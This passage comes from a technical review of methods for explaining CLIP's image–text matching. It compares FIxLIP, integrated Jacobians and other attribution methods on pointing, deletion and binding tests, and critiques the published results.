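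In another test, Baniecki and colleagues drew 1,000 random masks for each of 1,000 inputs. They used the explanation to predict CLIP's score for each masked input, then compared the predicted ranking with the actual one. They compared ranks because heatmap values aren't on the same scale as the score. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for the other methods and higher for FIxLIP.

This test favours FIxLIP, which chooses its values to minimise the prediction error on masks of the same kind. For each setting of p in the test masks, the best explanation was the FIxLIP version fitted with the same p. A correlation of 0.5 means that the rivals' values carry some information about masked scores, although Baniecki's team call them unfaithful.

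### Telling four objects apart

Pointing Game Recognition (PGR), which Baniecki and colleagues also introduced, directly evaluates word–region pairs. They combine four ImageNet photographs into one image, for example a church, a pizza, an iPod and a cat, and write a caption that names between one and four of them. A positive attribution between a word and a patch is correct if the patch belongs to the object that the word names, and a negative one is correct if the patch belongs to another object. PGR is the share of the total absolute attribution that is correct.

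For the dog and the ball, the correct table scores 1 and the swapped table scores 0. If a third of each word's contribution comes from the wrong object, the score is 0.67.

The results for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over 500 inputs, were:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
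| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Grad-ECLIP scores low because its heatmap has only one value per patch, which is used for every word, and no value is negative. When the caption names all four objects, each patch's value is correct for one word and wrong for the other three, so the score must be about 1/4 however good the map is. The limit is 1/3 with three objects and 1/2 with two, and Grad-ECLIP comes close to all of these limits. The small excess at four objects may come from patches that straddle two photographs, because a 7 × 7 grid can't be divided evenly in half. Shapley values can exceed the limits because some of them are negative.

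PGR therefore confirms that a single heatmap can't separate words, but it is informative mainly about second-order methods. For these, the chance level should be 0.5, not the 0.25 that Baniecki and colleagues give, because in a table of random values, half of them negative, each value has an even chance of having the right sign. The 0.25 level applies to positive values spread evenly over the image. Both second-order methods still score well above 0.5.

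Integrated Jacobians also lead on ViT-B/16 with four objects, scoring 0.87 against 0.81 for the best version of FIxLIP. FIxLIP leads only when the caption names a single object. FIxLIP's developers designed the test, so it is unlikely to be biased towards integrated Jacobians.

However, a higher PGR score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful explanation, because the test assumes that CLIP itself links each word to the right photograph. If CLIP partly matched "pizza" to the church, a faithful table would score lower for showing it, while a method that exaggerated the separation would score higher. Baniecki's team describe PGR as a sanity check against an assumed ground truth, and it can't show which of two methods is more faithful when their scores are as close as 0.92 and 0.86.

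#### CLIP and SigLIP 2

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Baniecki and colleagues used FIxLIP to compute PGR for CLIP, SigLIP 2 and its predecessor, SigLIP. With four objects, SigLIP 2 scored 0.89 and CLIP 0.85 at ViT-B/32. At ViT-B/16, SigLIP 2 scored 0.87, SigLIP 0.84 and CLIP 0.82.

They conclude that cross-modal interactions explain SigLIP 2 more faithfully than CLIP. SigLIP 2 may instead be better at keeping the objects apart, which would make sense because its training linked phrases to regions. Part of the gap at ViT-B/32 may also come from the grid, because SigLIP 2 takes slightly larger images, which gives an 8 × 8 grid with no patches straddling two photographs. SigLIP 2 still leads at ViT-B/16, where both models have a 14 × 14 grid.

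At size ViT-L/16, SigLIP 2's advantage over SigLIP almost disappears (0.85 against 0.84). Baniecki and colleagues report that smaller models are generally easier to explain. That holds for SigLIP 2, but SigLIP's scores are the same or slightly higher at the larger size.

### Why integrated Jacobians pass one test and fail another

Integrated Jacobians are best at telling several objects apart but poor at ranking sets of patches and tokens. Baniecki and colleagues think they rank sets poorly because the table contains only word–region pairs, with no values for single features or for pairs within the image or within the caption.

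The frisbee example shows why single features matter. CLIP's score depended on whether the disc, the word "frisbee" or both were hidden. A table with only this pair predicts the same score for all three cases, as does InteractionLIME's substitute model, so neither can rank them.

One could reply that the method excludes these effects by design, since it starts from the mixed difference. A fairer test would subtract from the masked scores what the image and the caption each contribute alone, then check whether the table predicts what remains.

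This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover interactions within an image. In the toy model used earlier, the image and the caption contribute nothing alone, so there is nothing to subtract. The integrated-Jacobian table and FIxLIP at p = 0.5 make the following predictions for it:

| Hidden feature | Actual score | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
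| Token 1 | 6 | 6 | 5.25 |

Integrated Jacobians rank the two cases in the wrong order. When patch 2 is missing, patch 1 keeps its half of the credit for their joint effect, although it can't produce that effect on its own. FIxLIP ranks them correctly because it assigns a separate value to the pair, and that value is dropped when patch 2 is missing.

Integrated Jacobians also usually assign values to positions in a deep layer, while the test hides patches of the input image. Even a value that is correct by its own definition may still fail to predict what happens when a patch is hidden.

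The two results are compatible because a table can score well on PGR by having the right signs in the right places, while ranking masked inputs also requires the right magnitude for everything that affects the score. Integrated Jacobians look like a good choice for finding which region CLIP matched to "ball", but they are a poor choice for predicting the score of a photograph with several parts missing.

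### Photographs with holes in them

All the deletion tests run CLIP on inputs unlike those it saw in training. Hooker and colleagues show that such inputs can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, where it reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of each test image's pixels with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

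A fall in CLIP's score after deletion could have the same cause. Comparing each method with a random deletion order controls for the number of missing patches, but not for their pattern. One large hole in the middle of a photograph may affect the encoder differently from small holes all over it.

Hooker's team propose testing attribution methods with a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR). They delete the pixels that a method ranks as most important from every training and test image, train new networks on the altered images, and measure how far accuracy falls. By this measure, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking at finding the pixels that are important to image classifiers.

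ROAR is hard to apply to CLIP because CLIP's training would have to be repeated for every explanation method and every level of deletion, which would take a very large amount of compute. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the attributions. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness, so retraining can introduce its own distortions.

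For their CLIP method, Baniecki and colleagues instead recommend a higher p to keep the changed inputs realistic. For the other CLIP method, Moeller and colleagues likewise replace an object's name in the caption with that of another plausible object, so the caption remains an ordinary sentence. An equivalent test for images would have to fill the object's place with a believable background.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

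*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection. It proves that attribution methods that are complete and linear can't guarantee better answers than random guessing to questions about small changes to an input. One such question is whether a model's output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Here "linear" means that when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

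In an example with one feature, x, the reference is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the reference, so a complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. But if x increases slightly from 1, model A's output rises and model B's falls.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. The theorem requires features that can vary continuously and a reference outside the range of the small changes to the input. The class must also include certain piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

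The theorem shows only that the guarantee fails in the worst case, not that attributions are usually misleading for trained networks. But the team's experiments suggest they often are. On five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Simple gradients and LIME did no better on the images.

#### Do they apply to tables of pairs?

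Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for methods that give each feature one value. In an appendix, they extend it to changes in several features at once, provided that the features' effects near the input add up. Each feature still has its own value, so neither version directly covers a table of values for pairs of features.

The argument carries over to each column of an integrated-Jacobian table. The entry for patch i and token j is cᵢ · tⱼ. With tⱼ fixed, this is the integrated-gradients value of patch i for g(a) · tⱼ, which measures how far the image vector extends in the token's direction. Each column is therefore a complete and linear attribution of an ordinary function of the image, and the theorem's limit applies to it if the layers after the hook are flexible enough. In that case, a high value for the disc and "frisbee" doesn't guarantee that making the disc slightly more prominent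 would strengthen the match.

The theorem doesn't apply to FIxLIP because FIxLIP isn't complete, meaning its values need not add up to the score. It may still be unreliable for small changes. LIME isn't complete either, and it was close to guessing on images. FIxLIP's values describe the effect of removing a patch or word entirely, not of changing it slightly.

Moeller and colleagues accept the objection. They advise caution about counterfactual conclusions and warn against treating their attributions as guaranteed to be faithful, but they still consider the attributions useful for matching words to regions. The theorem is compatible with this position because it concerns predictions about changes near the input, not the total difference from the reference.

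To answer a specific question about how a model responds to a change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. In their example, finding out whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate of over 90%. Checking one word–region pair in CLIP takes only four scores if the question is just what happens when both are removed.

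## Matching objects: where CLIP succeeds and fails

To find out how well CLIP matches objects in general, Moeller and colleagues ran integrated Jacobians on thousands of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. For each photograph, they took a noun in the caption, such as "frisbee", summed its columns of the attribution table, and compared the resulting heatmap with the object's box.

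About 3,500 image–caption pairs came from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. Another 500 came from Hard Negative Captions (HNC), in which a program writes captions of the form "subject predicate object" from a structured description of each image. The team used an object only if the photograph contained no other object of its class and its box was larger than one patch.

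### Scoring a heatmap against a box

Point Game Energy (PGE) is the share of the positive attribution that lies inside the box. If the positive values inside the frisbee's box sum to 0.06 and those outside it sum to 0.02, PGE is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. Point Game Accuracy (PGA) is the share of cases in which the patch with the highest value lies inside the box. A heatmap for "player" that peaks on a tennis player but spreads over the court counts as a success under PGA but has a PGE below 1.

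These are the COCO results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, in percent, with mPGE summarising PGE over all cases:

| Method | mPGE | PGA |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 72.3 | 79.0 |
| One-step table (Interaction-CAM) | 38.6 | 54.6 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 29.8 | 38.1 |
| InteractionLIME | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| ITSM, final outputs | 18.1 | 21.4 |

In 79% of cases, the image patch that contributed most to ViT-B/16's match with a noun lay inside the correct bounding box, although CLIP's training never linked words to regions. This percentage is called pointing game accuracy (PGA). Among other OpenAI models, ViT-B/32 reached a PGA of 69.1% and ResNet-50, a convolutional encoder, reached 76.9%, so the ability doesn't depend on the transformer design. ViT-B/16 did somewhat worse on the other datasets, with a PGA of 72.1% on Flickr30k and 65.0% on HNC.

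The comparison doesn't report a chance level. A uniform heatmap gets a PGE equal to the box's share of the image, and a patch picked at random lands in the box with the same probability. Without the average box size, we can't tell whether ITSM's 18.1 is better or worse than the score of a uniform heatmap. The inverted ITSM map, which should do about as well as integrated Jacobians in the deletion and insertion tests on this model, is missing here too.

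Moeller's team define mPGE as the median PGE, but their figures for a fine-tuned DFN model contradict this. They report an mPGE of 71.4, yet PGE exceeds 0.8 in 53.3% of cases, so the median must also exceed 0.8. The mPGE figures may be averages instead. They should still be comparable with one another if the team computed them all in the same way.

### Fine-tuning on captions

The OpenCLIP models did much worse than OpenAI's model until Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned them on COCO's training captions. The tuning took five passes through the data in batches of 64 pairs. It used CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss, with no boxes and no changes to the architecture. The table gives COCO results for base-sized models with 16-pixel patches:

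| Training data | mPGE before | mPGE after | PGA before | PGA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 83.2 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 54.3 | 74.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 77.1 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 56.0 | 75.1 |

CommonPool is the larger web collection from which DataComp's developers filtered their dataset, and MetaCLIP's developers balanced the topics in theirs.

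The untuned LAION model failed to locate a clock in one photograph, and in another it gave a negative attribution between a surfboard and the word "surfboard". The tuned model located both objects. Moeller's team conclude that CLIP models generalise poorly beyond their original training data and need explicit exposure to some kinds of object before they can match those objects to words.

The gains are large, and box size can't explain them because the boxes are the same before and after tuning. But the team tested each tuned model only on the dataset that supplied its training captions. A model tuned on COCO might do no better than the untuned model on Flickr30k, which would mean it had learned about COCO's scenes and caption style rather than about objects such as clocks.

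The untuned models' results also don't follow their ability to recognise objects. Shankar and colleagues list a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 73.5% for a ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp and 68.6% for OpenAI's. If the two studies used the same DataComp model, the better classifier has a much lower mPGE, 38.5 against 72.3. The two results are compatible, because a model can classify photographs well by relying on backgrounds, but they make failure to recognise the object a less obvious explanation for a low PGE.

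### Sheep, snowboards and the size of the box

Moeller and colleagues also averaged PGE separately for each of COCO's object classes. For the untuned LAION model, sheep had the highest average, 0.92, followed by bears and elephants. Snowboards had the lowest, 0.07, and cell phones and baseball bats were also near the bottom.

Large animals score highest and small equipment lowest, which is roughly the order that a uniform heatmap would produce. Suppose a sheep's box covers 9 × 9 patches of a 14 × 14 grid and a snowboard's covers 2 × 5. A uniform heatmap would score 81/196 = 0.41 for the sheep and 10/196 = 0.05 for the snowboard. Requiring each object to be the only one of its class may widen the gap, since this excludes flocks and leaves photographs of a single sheep, which probably fills more of the frame.

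Object size also affects the score when a heatmap is centred on the right object, because the same amount of blur lowers the score much more for a small object. If the attribution spreads evenly over the box and one patch beyond it on every side, the sheep scores 81/121 = 0.67 and the snowboard 10/28 = 0.36.

The study doesn't control for any of this. Its only rule about size is the one-patch minimum, and it gives no box sizes for the classes. A simple correction would subtract the box's share of the image, s, and rescale:

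corrected PGE = (PGE − s) / (1 − s)

A uniform map then scores 0 and a perfect one still scores 1. With the invented box sizes above, sheep would fall from 0.92 to 0.86 and snowboards from 0.07 to 0.02. The two ends of the ranking would stay the same, but classes in the middle could easily swap places.

Localisation does seem to fail for snowboards, whatever the cause. Even an object that fills just one patch would score 1/9 = 0.11 if its attribution spread evenly over that patch and the eight around it. Snowboards average only 0.07, so most of the positive attribution must usually lie farther away. The score of 0.92 for sheep is harder to interpret, because it is unclear how much of it comes from sheep that fill the picture.

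Fine-tuning brought the largest improvements for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks. Several of these objects are large, so small size can't have been the only reason for poor matching before fine-tuning. But the team measured improvement relative to the spread of values within a class, so a class with very consistent values could rank high after a modest rise.

Comparing classes only at similar box sizes, or pasting every object into an area of the same size, could make the ranking fairer. Baniecki and colleagues tested the separation of four objects using grids that already give each object about a quarter of the picture.

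### What the failures look like

To find out what goes wrong, Moeller's team collected COCO cases with a PGE below 0.2, about 200 for each of three models (OpenAI, LAION and DFN), and sorted them into five types:

- The scene contains objects that usually appear together, as in bathrooms, offices and baseball fields.
- The attribution is around the object but extends beyond its box.
- Something covers the object, or only part of it is visible.
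- The model matches the word to a different object.
- The scene is unusual or difficult to make out.

The first type accounts for about half of the failures in all three models. Moeller and colleagues suggest that contrastive training may not penalize CLIP enough for failing to separate objects that nearly always occur together. A snowy slope could stand in for a snowboard, just as a lawn could for a frisbee. They propose adding training examples, possibly synthetic, that break such correlations.

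A comparison group would make the claim that correlated objects cause failures much more convincing. COCO has many images of kitchens, bathrooms and sports fields. If half of the successful cases also come from such scenes, correlated objects aren't a special cause of failure. The team don't report what proportion of them do.

The boundaries between the types are also uncertain. A snowboard is small, often partly hidden under snow, and nearly always on a slope, so one photograph could fit three of the five types. The second type is hardly a model failure, and Moeller's team describe it as slight disagreement with the human annotations. It should be most common for small objects, because a little blur is enough to push their PGE below 0.2.

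### Negative values between mismatched objects

The heatmap for "dog" often shows a frisbee in the same picture in blue, which marks negative values. Moeller and colleagues tested how common this is on COCO photographs with at least two objects of different classes, each appearing once. They computed the attribution between each noun and its own object's box, and between each noun and the other object's box.

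A noun's attribution to its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. Its attribution to the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, or 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. The team conclude from this that CLIP can penalise mismatches as well as reward matches.

The first figure is strong evidence that CLIP distinguishes the objects, because the same method gives mostly positive values for the right pairs and mostly negative values for the wrong ones. Overlapping boxes may make this difference look smaller than it is. The box around a tennis player usually includes part of the racket, so some of the attribution between "racket" and the player's box comes from the racket itself.

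It is less clear whether the negative values are penalties, because their sign depends on the reference inputs. Suppose one coordinate of the image vector is the sum of a value from each patch, 0.8 for the disc and 0.2 for the dog, and "frisbee" adds 0.1 to the same coordinate of the caption vector. If the reference is a black image in which both patches have a value of 0, their entries for "frisbee" are 0.08 and 0.02. If it is a grey image in which both have a value of 0.5, the entries are 0.03 and −0.03. The dog's entry now looks like a penalty, although the model is the same and the disc's entry is still 0.06 higher.

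CLIP's division by length can also produce negative values. If the disc alone gives the image vector (0, 1) and the caption vector for "frisbee" is also (0, 1), the score is 1. Adding a dog contributes (1, 0), which makes the image vector (1, 1). Dividing by length turns this into about (0.71, 0.71), and the score falls to 0.71. The dog's direction is unrelated to frisbees, but it lowers the score because a vector of fixed length now represents both objects.

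If the caption names both objects, the same arithmetic gives each object a positive entry for its own noun and a negative one for the other. The COCO results show this pattern, which can arise without CLIP having learned that dogs are the wrong match for "frisbee". "Competition" would therefore be a safer word for it than "penalty".

A useful control would be to compute the same percentages for patches of plain background. If grass gets negative values for "frisbee" as often as the dog does, the negative values aren't specific to mismatched objects. The sizes of the values would also help, because counting signs treats −0.0001 and −0.1 alike. The wrong object gets a positive value in about a third of cases. Moeller's team reports that this is frequent in tennis courts, bathrooms, kitchens and streets, which is at least consistent with their account of correlated scenes.

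#### Whether to keep the negative values

Shankar and colleagues set negative values to zero and interpret them in nearly the opposite way from Moeller and colleagues, although Sebastian Padó co-wrote both papers. Shankar and colleagues cite the 2024 paper on approximate attributions in support, but that paper is about sentence encoders, so even a clear result there would need checking on CLIP.

They also found that the verb had no significant effect on raw attributions, but had a significant effect in all four models once they removed the negative values. This seems to be evidence against the negative values, though another of their treatments suggests a different explanation.

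That treatment, called Shift, raises the values of all objects in a picture by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes zero. It preserves the differences between objects, including those that involve negative values. Shankar's team measure the attribution to one object minus the average attribution to the others, which Shift can't change. Yet shifted attributions showed a significant effect in three of the four models.

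Something other than the shift must have made the difference, probably rescaling, since the team describes scaling each picture's values to a common total when removing the negative ones. Raw values can be much larger for some pictures than for others, so a few pictures with extreme values could hide the effect. If so, the poor results with raw attributions are mainly a problem of scale. Removing the negative values still did slightly better than shifting them, with four models instead of three, but the experiment had only 18 pictures.

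*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* presents CLIP4DM, which relies on negative attributions to find caption words that don't fit the image. It outperformed other methods that had no training for this task and came close to some that did. However, its developers had to rework the gradient calculation to make negative values indicate a misfit. CLIP4DM also gives only one value per word, so it can't show which image region a word conflicts with.

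Negative values can therefore indicate mismatches, but the sign of a single entry in an integrated-Jacobian table is weak evidence. Comparing two entries, such as the disc's and the dog's values for "frisbee", is safer because the comparison depends less on where zero is. Recomputing the table with a different reference image would test whether the sign stays the same.

### Replacing one noun

Changing the caption is a more direct test because it shows how CLIP's actual score changes. Moeller and colleagues took correct captions and replaced one object with a different but plausible one. They made one set of these captions automatically with the HNC procedure and wrote another by hand for a sample of 100 COCO pairs. They then measured the changes in the score and in the attribution between the noun and the original object's box.

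| Dataset | Score fell | Attribution fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, written by hand | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HNC, automatic | 89.1% | 74.1% |

CLIP's similarity score usually fell when the caption contained the wrong noun, and the attribution to the object's box usually fell too. The COCO sample is small, and 95.2% can't be a share of exactly 100 comparisons, so the actual count must have been slightly different.

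These results don't show whether CLIP penalizes wrong nouns. If "frisbee" has an attribution of 0.05 for the disc and its replacement, "ball", has 0.02, the wrong noun still contributes positively to the caption's score. The drop in attribution is enough to lower the score without a penalty.

On HNC, the score fell in 89.1% of pairs, but the attribution to the object's box fell in only 74.1%, so in at least 15% of pairs the score fell and the attribution didn't. Changing a noun also changes how the text encoder represents the words after it, so some of the loss may appear in other columns of the table. The new noun may also conflict with the rest of the scene, or the attribution may be wrong. We can't tell from the percentages alone which of these explanations apply.

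Even on COCO, where the two percentages are equal, different captions may have produced the two falls, and a large fall in attribution may not have gone with a large fall in score. Moeller's team plot the two changes in separate histograms. Plotting one against the other for each caption would show whether the attribution explains how much the score changed, which is a harder test than predicting only the direction of the change.

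### Is the model wrong, or the heatmap?

A low PGE can mean that CLIP matched the word to the wrong region, or that CLIP used the right region and the attribution missed it. The comparison of methods shows that the second does happen, since mPGE for the same photographs and OpenAI model ranged from 18.1 to 72.3 depending on the method. From the ITSM maps alone, one would conclude that this model could hardly locate anything.

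Correlated scenes can be misleading in the same way. *gScoreCAM* (Chen et al., 2022) shows a COCO photograph of a tennis player for which an older heatmap method, ScoreCAM, highlights both the racket and the court. The highlighted region's overlap with the correct box counted as zero. ScoreCAM combines all the channels in a layer of the image encoder. When Chen and colleagues kept only the 300 channels with the highest gradients, the heatmap concentrated on the object. Someone who saw only the ScoreCAM map would have concluded that CLIP confuses rackets with courts.

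The tidier map isn't necessarily more faithful, because CLIP may have used the court. A high PGE can also be misleading, since a method that favoured prominent foreground objects would score well on photographs with one large object, whichever word it was given. This is unlikely to fully explain the scores of integrated Jacobians, because their heatmaps change with the word in the four-object test and the cross-object results.

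The four-score comparison from the masking methods can help with individual cases. Take a photograph of a snowboarder for which the table puts nearly all of the attribution for "snowboard" on the slope. Edit the photograph so that believable snow covers the board, and replace "snowboard" in the caption with a more general word, such as "board". Suppose the scores are:

| | "snowboard" | "board" |
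|---|---|---|
| Snowboard visible | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Snowboard removed | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The word "snowboard" adds 0.05 to the score whether or not the snowboard is in the image, so the interaction is zero. CLIP matched the word to something else, and the table correctly shows the attribution elsewhere. If the score without the snowboard were 0.25 for the first caption and still 0.24 for the second, the interaction would be 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. CLIP would then have used the snowboard, and the attributions in the table would fail to show it.

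Removing the snowboard from a photograph may not show whether CLIP can recognise it. If either the snowboard or the slope is enough for a match, removing only the snowboard changes little. A second photograph with the snowboard against a neutral background would show whether CLIP can match the word without the usual scenery, which matters more to a developer than where a heatmap peaks.

The attribution itself is easier to check, by recomputing the table at an earlier layer, with another reference image or with more integration steps. If the peak moves from the slope to the snowboard, the original heatmap was unreliable. If it stays on the slope, a model failure becomes more likely, though all the versions could share the same error.

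Moeller and colleagues had most of what they needed for such a test. They could have taken the 200 or so captions with the lowest PGE, replaced the noun in each with a plausible wrong one, and checked whether the score still fell. A consistent fall would show that CLIP still distinguished the two nouns in those photographs, even though the heatmap missed the object. CLIP could be using the scenery to do this, so the test would also need an edited image.

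Shankar and colleagues describe a case that remains open for the same reason. For "The chef will slice the fish", their best model's heatmap doesn't highlight the fish even after the sentence has named it, and they conclude that the model fails to identify it. They may be right, but the heatmap alone can't establish that. Testing it would take four scores, one for each pairing of a caption (with "fish" or "bread") and a picture (with or without the fish).

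## Attribute words: colour, material and binding to objects

In the main study of CLIP with second-order attributions, Moeller and colleagues measured nouns. Shankar and colleagues applied the same method to verbs, and the four-object test of Baniecki and colleagues uses object names such as "church" and "pizza". No published study seems to test adjectives with second-order attributions. Evidence about how CLIP handles words like "red" or "metal" comes from ordinary heatmaps, captions with swapped words, and classifiers trained on CLIP's vectors.

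The results for nouns don't carry over to attributes. When Moeller's team replaced an object in a caption, the new caption contained a word that didn't fit the picture. Swapping the colours in "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" gives "a red cylinder and a yellow cube", and every word still fits. A model that only matches single words to the picture would give a lower score to the caption with the wrong noun, but the same score to both colour captions.

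### Highlighting, selection and binding

The statement that CLIP understands "red" can mean at least three things:

- Highlighting: the patches with the highest values for "red" show something red.
- Selection: if the picture contains several red things, the highest values for "red" are on the one that the caption calls red.
- Binding: the score falls when the caption swaps the colours of two objects.

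An attribution table can look right on highlighting and selection even if binding fails. Suppose a toy model's shared space has four coordinates, for yellow, red, cylinder and cube. The references are zero, and vectors are not divided by their length. In a picture of a yellow cylinder and a red cube, the cylinder's region contributes (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) to the image vector, and the cube's region contributes (0, 0.3, 0, 0.3).

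On the text side, suppose that half of each colour's effect has moved to the noun after it:

| Token | "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" | "a red cylinder and a yellow cube" |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) |
| "red" | (0, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0, 0) |
| "cylinder" | (0.1, 0, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0) |
| "cube" | (0, 0.1, 0, 0.2) | (0.1, 0, 0, 0.2) |
| Sum | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |

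The dot products with the two regions give these attributions:

| Token | True caption, cylinder region | True caption, cube region | Swapped caption, cylinder region | Swapped caption, cube region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| "red" | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| "cylinder" | 0.09 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| "cube" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

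The true and swapped captions both score 0.24, although their attributions differ. Every word in the true caption has its whole value on the right object, while "cylinder" in the swapped caption has a value of 0.03 on the cube, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model detected that the red object isn't a cylinder. The scores are equal because they depend only on the sum of the token vectors, which is always the caption vector minus the reference. Swapping the colours moves 0.1 from one noun's vector to the other's and leaves that sum unchanged.

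Selection can succeed for an equally weak reason. If the picture also contains a red ball with a contribution of (0, 0.3, 0, 0), the column for "red" gives 0.03 to both the cube and the ball, so it doesn't select either. The heatmap for "red cube" gives 0.12 to the cube and 0.06 to the ball, because the noun adds to the cube's value. A viewer who saw only this heatmap would conclude that CLIP had found the right red object.

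Binding "red" to the cube involves at least three features: two words and a region. A table of pairs has no entry for a three-way effect. FIxLIP includes pairs of words, but it also has to spread the effect over several pairs.

### What "red" and "cube" can hold

The toy model moves colour from the adjective to the noun because CLIP's text encoder processes words from left to right, so the vector at "cube" can hold information about "red" but not the reverse. The column for "red" can still change with the next word, since the end token combines all the words and the weight it gives to "red" depends on the others. But only the vectors at "cube" or later can hold the information that the cube is red, so the noun's column is the better place to look for binding. In the toy model, when the colours swap, the value for "cube" on its own region falls by 0.03 and the column for "red" doesn't change.

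In "a cube that is red", the adjective comes after the noun, so only the adjective can encode the combination. Comparing the columns for "red" across differently worded captions would therefore mix up binding with word order. Even the simple swap has this problem, because "red" follows "a yellow cylinder and a" in one caption and only "a" in the other.

*TIE* (2026) reports how strongly words attend to each other in the first layer of two CLIP text encoders. Attention separated correct adjective-noun pairs, such as "yellow" and "cylinder", from incorrect ones, such as "yellow" and "cube", with an AUC of 0.98 in one encoder and 0.965 in the other. The AUC is the probability that a correct pair ranks above an incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance. After a correction for the distance between the words, the AUC fell to 0.65 and 0.62, so most of the apparent binding came from adjectives standing next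 to their nouns.

Masking the adjective in the first layer often removed the attribute from a text-to-image model's output images. Masking it in later layers had much less effect, possibly because other token positions already held the colour by then. Integrated Jacobians usually start at the second-last layer, so a low value for "red" there would be weak evidence that the word had little effect.

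### Heatmaps for colour, shape, material, size and location

Zhao and colleagues tested highlighting with Grad-ECLIP on 50 images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. They prompted CLIP with one attribute at a time, as in "red object" or "left object", and compared the heatmap with the outlines of the objects that fit. A segmentation model drew the outlines from the recorded object positions, and the team checked them by hand. The table gives two of their five measures, cosine similarity and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions:

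| | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Colour is best and location worst on both measures, but the order of shape and material differs between them. As a baseline, a uniform heatmap has a cosine similarity of √f with outlines covering a fraction f of the image. It would reach 0.67 only if the red objects covered 44% of the image, which is unlikely in a CLEVR scene. It would reach 0.28 if the outlines covered 8%, so the heatmaps for location may be no better than uniform ones.

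The team also reports correlations below 0.05 between heatmaps and outlines for every attribute, including colour. This is hard to reconcile with a cosine similarity of 0.67 unless the correlations are on another scale. The ranking of the attributes is safer to rely on than the absolute figures.

Words for size and position seem to have little effect even next to a noun. In one scene, the heatmap for "small cube" hardly differed from the one for "cube", and the heatmap for "left red thing" looked much like the one for "red". Zhao's team then compared "sphere" with "left sphere" and found that adding "left" didn't change how well the heatmap matched the left-hand sphere.

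These are all first-order results for short prompts. They measure whether an attribute's heatmap falls on matching objects, and a model could score well without binding attributes to objects.

The team's experiment with two-word phrases tests binding more directly. Adding the heatmaps of an adjective and a noun gave a map with a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the phrase's own heatmap. Multiplying them, which leaves high values only where both words have them, gave 0.787. If CLIP took "red cube" to mean something that is both red and a cube, the product should match better. Multiplying also makes a map more peaked, which biases the comparison slightly against the product, but the result is what one would expect if CLIP treated "red cube" roughly as "red" plus "cube".

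Adding up the effects of separate words can look like understanding how they combine. In a photograph of three toys, adding a colour word to "toy" moved the highlight to the right toy, because that toy matched both words. The method is less successful when no object matches both. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) applied Grad-CAM, an older heatmap method, to a picture of a red square and a green circle. "A green circle" highlighted the circle, but "a green square" split the highlight between the two shapes. This is only one picture, and Grad-CAM is a weak method for CLIP. In Zhao's ImageNet comparison, its heatmap peaked on the labelled object in only 18% of cases.

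### Each vector holds the binding, but the comparison loses it

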